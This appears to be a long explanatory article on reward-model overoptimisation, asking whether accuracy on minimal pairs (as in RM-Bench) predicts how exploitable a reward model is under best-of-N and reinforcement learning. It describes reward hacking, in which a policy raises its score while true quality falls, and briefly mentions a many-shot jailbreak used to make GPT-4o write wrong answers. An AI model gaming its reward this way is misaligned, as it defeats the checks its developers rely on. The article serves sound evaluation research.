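# Does reward model accuracy on minimal pairs predict how exploitable it will be?

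## What are reward models, minimal pairs and exploitation?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that scores the answer's quality. The score stands in for something slower or more expensive, such as a person's judgement or a check that the answer is correct. Developers use these scores to train a language model, adjusting it so that its answers score higher. When the scores imitate human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, developers can also have the model write several answers and keep only the one with the highest score. In both cases, the language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*.

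No reward model agrees perfectly with the judgement it replaces, and heavy optimisation against an imperfect score can produce bad answers that score well. Developers want to predict how bad this will get, since training a policy against every candidate reward model is expensive. The standard test avoids that training by counting how often the reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. A harder version uses minimal pairs, in which the two answers are almost the same except that one is right and the other wrong. Whether the harder version better predicts what happens under optimisation is an empirical question. The relevant studies use similar names for different measurements, so the terms need careful definition.

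### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

The training data are comparisons. Each consists of a prompt x and two answers, of which a human annotator (or another model) preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a number, r(x, y), in place of the next word. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the strengths of two competitors into the odds that one beats the other:

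P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss that training minimises, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set out in this form, is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that the annotator made. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding five to every score would not change the loss. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so a mistake about a kind of answer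 that no pair contains does not increase the loss.

To test the finished model, researchers set aside labelled pairs and compute its pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = (number of test pairs with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / (number of test pairs)

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so scoring the better answer higher by 0.01 counts as much as scoring it higher by 5. Accuracy also depends on both the reward model and the set of pairs, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the distribution of pairs in its definition. One reward model in the paper, trained entirely on answers from a public dataset, ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the answers came from that dataset, but 59% when they came from the policy it was about to guide. Answers sampled from the policy being optimised are called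 *on-policy* answers.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simpler method is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the winner. Nothing in the policy changes, yet the answers that come out follow a different distribution from the answers that went in. Researchers measure the size of that shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance: for each answer that comes out, take the logarithm of how much more probable it has become, and average. For best-of-N the usual formula is

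KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the *nat*. The formula comes from ranking. Give each possible answer its percentile u in the starting policy's range of scores. One random answer has a percentile spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. For N = 64 it comes to 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats, which means that a winning answer is typically some 24 times as probable under best-of-64 as under the starting policy. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.69 nats after that, and large distances become very expensive to reach.

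Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, for which the true distance can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The bound is close to the true distance when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among its N samples, as is normal for long answers.

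In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats with the updated policy for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty that grows with the KL distance from the starting policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps each update small and trains a second network to predict scores, so that each answer's score can be compared with the expected one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's mean and spread.

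Best-of-N can only pick among answers sampled from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy step by step, so it can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never have produced. A reward model that is not exploited under best-of-N may therefore still be exploited under reinforcement learning.

### The gold-reward experiment

Most later work takes the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) as its template. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimisation proceeds. This would have required an enormous number of human labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing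 and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, and tracked true reward throughout, defined as the gold model's score.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. This is *overoptimisation*. For best-of-N a very simple curve fitted the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and the starting policy at zero,

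R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate at which true reward improves, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL distance is four times that at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before they ran the experiment out to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so the fit at the far end was a real prediction. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and used far more KL distance for the same change in gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance is a poor measure for comparing optimisers. Larger proxies and more training data each raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation.

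A gold model only stands in for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. The pattern does not depend on using a gold model, though. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall under best-of-N in the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original result with openly available models. They also found that taking the lowest score from several reward models almost eliminated the decline under best-of-N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

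Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This result describes the height of the peak, not the loss after it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved under fairly general conditions that true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point, so it may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

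### Poor performance is not exploitation

An optimised policy can disappoint for quite different reasons, and the literature often reports them with a single number.

A policy can learn little even from an accurate reward model. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair exactly as their gold model did but gave all the answers nearly the same score. Reinforcement learning uses differences in score to update the policy, so training against this perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward more slowly than training against several inaccurate ones. The reward model slowed learning but did not steer the policy toward worse answers. Best-of-N would have been unaffected, because it uses only the ranking.

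A policy can also improve but end with a lower gold reward than it could have reached. Detecting this requires comparing it with a policy optimised directly against the gold reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call this shortfall *regret* in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Regret can be large even when the policy improved at every step.

Exploitation occurs when the policy gains score while losing true reward. Khalaf and colleagues define it by a threshold in optimisation strength, beyond which expected true reward drops below its value at the threshold even though the score and the KL distance keep increasing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clear example, in which a policy trained on medical questions was scored against written marking criteria. Its gold score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score it was training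 on kept rising to 72%.

An invented example shows how final correctness can be confused with resistance to exploitation. Suppose a policy starts with 50% of its answers correct, and training against a perfect checker would raise that to 70%. Training against reward model A raises it only to 51%. With B, it rises to 60% and stays there. With C, it reaches 63%, then falls to 55% as the policy's score continues to rise. A study that records only final correctness would rank C above A, although C is the only reward model the policy exploited. Such a study may still help a developer who wants the best policy, but it can't show which reward model is hardest to exploit.

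The terminology adds to the confusion. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. This is a looser usage, because a gap also opens when both scores rise and one rises faster. A reward model can also be wrong without being exploitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same constant, and best-of-N against it still works perfectly.

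*Exploitability* is the amount of true reward a policy loses as its score rises, for a stated optimiser and amount of optimisation. The amount matters because the same reward model can look safe at best-of-16 and fail badly at best-of-10,000.

### Minimal pairs and the two rival predictors

A minimal pair is a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt that are otherwise as similar as possible. Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One answer correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The other says "entanglement" instead of "superposition" and is otherwise identical. A publicly available reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Pairwise accuracy counts this as a success, even though a lead of 0.01 gives the correct answer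 only about a 50.25% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula.

When a program can check the answer, the edit can be automated. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used a fixed rule to replace the final number of a math solution, or to change one operator or constant in a piece of code, and kept the first change that a verifier confirmed was wrong.

The two candidate predictors of exploitability use the same accuracy formula on different pairs. *Preference accuracy* is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly on a broad, mixed test set, where the two answers may differ in many ways, such as length, tone and completeness. *Minimal-pair accuracy* is the same share when every pair is minimal. Gao and colleagues proposed a version of the first predictor, using loss on ordinary held-out comparisons between answers sampled from the policy. They hypothesised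 that two reward models with equal loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of model size and data had produced them, and they found weak evidence for this. To be the better predictor, minimal-pair accuracy would have to distinguish between reward models that perform equally well on such comparisons but differ in how robust they are to optimisation.

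## Why might near-identical pairs reveal what average accuracy hides?

Minimal pairs for reward models grew out of an older problem in natural language processing. By 2020, language programs were beating people on some standard tests but still failing on very simple sentences. Part of the trouble was that researchers usually collected one large set of examples and held some back for testing, so the test examples had the same quirks as the training examples.

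SNLI, a well-known dataset, shows how much this can matter. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a network that saw only the second sentence. It chose the right label 69% of the time, about twice as often as a program that always picks the most common label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, attribute such results to systematic gaps in the data. For example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI pairs labelled as implications. Because the test set has the same gap, relying on it doesn't lower a program's score.

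### Editing a test item until its label changes

Linguists use the term "minimal pair" for two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat". Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to test sets. An expert edits a test item slightly so that the correct label changes but little else does. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs with "talks". If that phrase is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs with "demanded". A program that always picks the same attachment will get one sentence right and the other wrong.

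The formal definition starts from a test item x and a distance d between texts. All the items x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, together with their correct labels, form the local decision boundary around x. A *contrast set* C(x) is any sample of those items, usually chosen so that their labels differ from the label of x. A model is *contrast consistent* on the set if it labels every item correctly, and the reported score also requires it to get the original right:

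contrast consistency = (number of sets with every item correct) / (number of sets)

Gardner and colleagues gave no formula for d and left the experts to judge what counts as a small change. Consistency is much stricter than accuracy. If a set holds an original and one edit with the opposite label, a model that ignores the edit gives the same answer to both, so it scores 50% on accuracy and zero on consistency.

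The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Attach a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
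| PERSPECTRUM | Judge whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out who or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Use common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

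The rows use different metrics and models, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable. The attachment result is the most telling because the same parser attaches 95.7% of words correctly on a standard newspaper test, yet its consistency of 17.3% is below the 25% that coin flips between two attachments would give. Harder questions do not explain most of the drops. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. But on Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions probably explain some of the model's drop.

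Kaushik and colleagues had used a similar procedure a year earlier, with crowd workers instead of experts. The workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the verdict, changing only what they needed to. An older type of network, trained on 1,700 original reviews, correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. The accuracy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on both originals and rewrites raised both models' accuracy on the rewrites above 90%.

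The problem was visible in simpler models from the same study, which treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Workers who rewrote a negative review of a horror film to make it positive had no reason to delete "horror", so the word appeared once under each label and predicted nothing. The method is attractive because holding a feature constant across a pair stops it from predicting the label.

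### Changes that should and should not alter the output

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests borrowed from software engineering. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple labelled items to test one skill, such as handling negation. An *invariance test* checks that the output stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A *directional test* makes a change whose effect is known. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make a program rate it as more positive.

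The researchers ran these tests on the paid services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered for judging whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed 100% of the time and Google's failed 90.4% of the time. In the directional test, Google's service gave a more positive score to 34.6% of tweets after the researchers added an insult.

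These categories also apply to reward models. A minimal pair is a directional test because the edit makes a correct answer wrong, so the score should fall. A content-preserving edit, which changes wording or format but not quality, is an invariance test, so the score should hardly change.

Newer language models show the same kind of gap, though some show much less of it. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, after a paraphrase. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions with four reformulations each and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4, both with extended reasoning switched off, each answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly.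 But GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on only 60.3% of questions and GPT-5.4 on 86.6%, a 26-point difference that accuracy on the original questions did not show. Minimal pairs would have to reveal similar differences between reward models with equal preference accuracy.

Gardner, Kaushik and Ribeiro and their colleagues all tested fixed classifiers on texts that came from people or templates, with no optimiser searching for texts that the classifiers would misjudge. Their results show that small edits expose errors, but not how much an optimiser would gain from those errors. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A model that fails has the boundary wrong somewhere, but a model that passes may still have it wrong, because nobody can label every item near the original example.

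### A reward model that passes the test and still fails

Consider an invented reward model, used here purely as an illustration, with the formula

score = c + 0.4s

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s counts steps of attractive style, such as extra length, a bulleted list or bold headings. This reward model knows which answers are correct. It also has a bias.

In a same-style pair, both answers have the same style value s. The correct one scores 1 + 0.4s and the wrong one scores 0.4s, so the difference is always 1 and the reward model ranks every such pair correctly. The same would be true if the weight on style were 0 or 40, or if the model added any other function of style to the rest of the score. Same-style pairs therefore cannot detect a style bias of this sort. They could detect a style bias only if style changed how the model scored correctness, for example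 if the model failed to penalize errors written in a confident tone.

A crossed-style pair gives the wrong answer the more attractive style. With a lead of k steps for the wrong answer, the margin in favour of the correct one is

margin = 1 − 0.4k

The margin is 0.6 at one step and 0.2 at two, so the reward model still ranks both pairs correctly. At three steps the margin is −0.2, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. This reward model would score 100% on a test with only same-style pairs and crossings of one or two steps.

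Suppose we use best-of-N sampling to optimise against this reward model. On a hard prompt, the policy writes a plain correct answer 50% of the time, a plain wrong answer 40% of the time, and a wrong answer with three steps of style 10% of the time. These score 1, 0 and 1.2 respectively. Best-of-N returns a stylish wrong answer whenever the samples include one. It returns a correct answer when the samples include at least one correct answer and no stylish wrong ones, which has probability 0.9^N − 0.4^N.

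| N | Average score of the returned answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 66.5% |
| 8 | 1.11 | 43.0% |
| 16 | 1.16 | 18.5% |
| 64 | 1.20 | 0.1% |

This is overoptimisation in miniature. The score climbs throughout, while correctness rises, peaks at N = 3 and then collapses.

The collapse depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy could also write correct answers with three steps of style, those would score 2.2, and best-of-N would select them at large N. The bias would then make answers long and heavily formatted, but they would still be correct. Exploitation in this example requires a policy that adds style more easily to wrong answers than to right ones, or one that often cannot solve the problem.

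A test with three-step crossings would have caught the fault. RM-Bench includes crossed pairs, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model relying on length or formatting does poorly on them. How wide the crossings must be depends on how much style the policy can add, which a test designer may not know in advance.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model that had high test accuracy but failed when a policy was optimised against it. The model was trained on comparisons between simulated movements of a robot arm bringing a spoon to a patient's mouth, and it ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. But nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance.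 The reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

The policy trained on this reward succeeded 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. In a scratching task, a reward model with 92.8% accuracy produced a policy that succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% under the true reward. The learned rewards also scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the policies failed because the rewards were wrong, not because they were poorly optimised. Tien and colleagues used ordinary pairs, not minimal ones, and these figures measure the final policy's success, not how far it had fallen from a peak.

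### Why broad preference data hide the same fault

Style and quality usually go together, so a reward model can rank most ordinary pairs correctly by judging style instead of quality. A broader version of the invented example uses a test set that pairs right answers with wrong ones. The right answer has the more attractive style in 70% of pairs and equal style in 20%. The wrong answer has the more attractive style in the other 10%, and in 2% of all pairs it leads by three steps. The table compares three reward models on this test set, with coin flips to settle ties.

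| Score | Broad test set | Same-style pairs | Crossed by one or two steps | Crossed by three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| c + 0.4s | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| s | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A reward model that relies only on style scores 80% on the broad set but can only guess on same-style pairs. Those pairs are therefore good at detecting a reward model that cannot recognise correctness, but they cannot detect one that recognises correctness and also overvalues style. The broad set barely detects that fault either.

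Length can closely track intended quality in legal writing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. A program that only counted words would therefore have recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while the lawyers' choices matched it 66.9% of the time.

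The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the best ones. In 300 matched comparisons, the win rate of the best documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues describe this with a formula much like the invented one. If Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length, the win rate is 0.5 + Q + L before the change and 0.5 + Q − L after it. Solving gives 7.0 percentage points for Q and 13.3 for L. The estimates are uncertain, and some of L may be real quality, since a longer document can contain more useful analysis.

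In the same data, the win rate was 64.0% when the two original documents were closest in length and 65.7% when they were furthest apart, so lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. If a reward model behaved this way, a third step of style would add little to its score, and passing the smaller crossings would be more reassuring than the invented example's formula, c + 0.4s, suggests.

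Similar patterns appear in the data used to train reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training comparisons behind several popular reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or length, and kept the rest as similar as they could. Across five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This difference became visible only once each feature varied by itself.

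Test sets can contain these cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used reward model benchmark, for surface features that predict which answer is labeled "better". Markdown headers were among the cues in the subset on factual accuracy. Natural counterexamples exist, but researchers have to search for them. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 real comparisons in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting.

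The labels themselves may favour style. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, even after the analysis accounted for the prompt and the model that wrote the answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer without being safer. When such labels make up the test set, a reward model that shares their bias scores higher because of it, and removing the bias can lower its accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which two methods of reducing reliance on length lowered preference accuracy. These methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so the lost accuracy may not all have come from bias.

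### When tiny differences may not matter

A reward model can do badly on minimal pairs and still be safe to optimise against, because the candidates in best-of-N sampling may also differ in method, completeness and other ways. If a reward model can barely distinguish "superposition" from "entanglement" in an otherwise identical answer, this does harm only when the policy produces the wrong version and best-of-N selects it.

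CheckList offers some support for this view, although Ribeiro and colleagues drew the opposite lesson. BERT failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end of the sentence, yet it correctly classified 91.5% of natural film-review sentences containing a negation. They concluded that accuracy on the natural sentences was misleading. One could equally conclude that film reviewers seldom write the sentences BERT gets wrong, and that someone who only wants to sort film reviews can tolerate the fault.

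That defence is weaker for a reward model, because optimisation favours high-scoring answers, so a rare error can become common if it scores highly. In the invented example, the stylish wrong answer made up 10% of the policy's samples but 99.9% of what best-of-64 returned.

How much a small mistake costs matters as well. Let q be an answer's true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the reward model's score r is never off by more than ε. Then the answer it picks from any group satisfies

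q(picked) ≥ r(picked) − ε ≥ r(best) − ε ≥ q(best) − 2ε

The loss can't exceed 2ε. If quality comes in degrees, as it does for an essay, a reward model with a small ε may confuse many near-identical answers with almost no loss. Correctness in mathematics is usually all or nothing, so one wrong digit takes q from 1 to 0. A reward model that scores the wrong version as high as the right one must have an ε of at least 0.5, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger for open-ended writing than for problems with a single right answer.

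Some of a model's trouble with edited text may also come from the text being unfamiliar and have little to do with the detail under test. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their older network, trained only on rewritten reviews, scored 62.5% on the originals. In Gu and Chen's experiment, switching on extended reasoning cut GPT-5.4's consistency on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, mainly because the model kept answering "Cannot be determined". This failure looks more like excessive caution than an inability to follow the logic.

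The objection also assumes that the policy's answers are varied. A policy's answers to the same prompt often share a method and much of their wording, so they probably resemble minimal pairs more closely than answers from different models do. This may partly explain why the reward model that Razin and colleagues tested was much less accurate on its policy's answers than on its public dataset, though unfamiliar text could also explain the drop. Near-identical candidates will probably become more common as policies improve, because a strong policy's remaining mistakes are more often single slips in otherwise sound solutions.

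## How are minimal pairs built for reward models, and how do reward models score on them?

Early tests of reward models often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model and counted the strong model's answer as better. These pairs are easy to make, but the two models write differently, so a reward model can score well by detecting the stronger model's style. Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench in 2024 to prevent this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote all the right answers and most of the wrong ones, and every answer comes in three styles.

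### Where RM-Bench's wrong answers come from

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains, and the method for producing wrong answers differs between them.

The 129 chat prompts come closest to true minimal pairs. For each, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to a factual question. The researchers then made it insert factual errors into that answer with a "many-shot jailbreak", a long prompt filled with examples of the unwanted behaviour. Human annotators checked that the first answer was right and that the second contained the errors, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.

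GPT-4o answered each of the 529 maths and 228 code prompts several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. These pairs are only loosely minimal because the answers are separate attempts, not edits of one text. The two answers may use different methods, and a reward model may prefer one for reasons unrelated to the mistake. However, the candidates in best-of-N are also separate attempts by one model, so these pairs may resemble them more closely than edited text does.

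The 441 safety pairs are hardly minimal, because each contrasts a refusal with a reply that answers the prompt, and the two differ in almost every word. In 157 of them, the prompt only looks alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the refusal is the wrong answer. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful, the refusal is the right answer, and the wrong answer is a harmful reply from a different, uncensored model.

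Edits of a single text therefore make up only about 10% of RM-Bench's prompts.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o's default answers are long and use Markdown headings, bold text and bulleted lists. Liu and colleagues kept these as the most elaborate style. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer in all three styles, which gives nine comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one.

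| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Normal accuracy* is the average of the three diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style. *Hard accuracy* is the average of the three cells where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and *easy accuracy* is the average of the three where the right answer does. The headline score averages all nine cells and weights the four domains equally.

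The Schrödinger's cat example includes a crossed pair. A third answer repeats the mistake of writing "entanglement" for "superposition" and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model that scored the correct answer 4.48 and the short wrong one 4.47 gave this longer wrong answer 4.66. The mistake lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has only a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the longer wrong one.

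Answer length differs between styles much more in chat than in code. Right answers in chat average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise style and 423 with Markdown, while those in code average 503 and 664. Length also differs within same-style pairs. In chat, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, so a preference for length can lower Normal accuracy too.

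Hard accuracy also covers only pairs whose responses differ by one or two style levels, so it would not detect the bias of the invented reward model c + 0.4s if each level counts as one step.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best model averaged 70.1%, but its Hard accuracy was 46.6%, which is below chance. On Hard pairs in maths and code it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it chose the more elaborate wrong answer about 70% of the time. Its overall average was raised by a score of 95.7% on safety, where the pairs are least alike. It averaged 61.5% over the other three domains.

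The table sets the 2024 results beside later ones.

| Reward model | Reported | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
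| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on older Skywork data | 2026 | 66.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

SOLAR's row shows why Hard accuracy is misleading by itself. SOLAR scored higher when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, which suggests it favours plain answers. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer, regardless of correctness, would score 100% on Hard, 0% on Easy and about 50% on Normal.

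The large improvement came in July 2025 with *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a series of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons selected through a mix of human checking and automatic labelling. The best version also learned from comparisons that this process had rejected, with the labels reversed. It reached 96.0%, 26 points above the best average of the year before.

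Later work has not overtaken it. *Skill-RM* (2026), which has language models judge answers with a packaged evaluation procedure, reports 91.5% for its better version. For *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two answers and decide which ones matter. They report 76.1% and call this state of the art, but their comparison omits the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% and also omits that series. Code remains difficult for models of this kind, and the best *RIGHTDIFF* model scores 63.2% on it.

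RM-Bench still separates most reward models, mainly by Hard accuracy. Within the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Easy accuracy ranges from 90.3% to 97.6%, while Hard accuracy ranges from 54.8% to 93.5%. Training on old data still produces the old weakness, as shown by the Gemma model that *Patterning in Practice* used as a baseline in September 2026. But the best reward models score so high that the benchmark has little room left to distinguish them.

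The same Skywork model that scores 96% gets only 83.4% on JudgeBench, whose pairs come from difficult problems, so a high score on one benchmark does not mean that a reward model recognises correct answers everywhere. Models can also rank differently on different benchmarks. The larger version of *Skill-RM* scores lower than the smaller one on RM-Bench (84.2% against 91.5%) but higher on JudgeBench (85.2% against 82.1%).

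*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that fixed test items can enter training data over time, even when researchers made them by transforming older ones. RM-Bench is public, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected their comparisons from more than 40 public sources, so the two may overlap, though these scores cannot establish that.

### Equal preference accuracy, unequal Hard accuracy

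Results collected by Liu, Zeng and colleagues show that some reward models with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests score differently on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, a broad test that became the standard in 2024, an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 94.3% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 93.7%. On RM-Bench, the newer model leads by 14 points on Normal and 28 on Hard.

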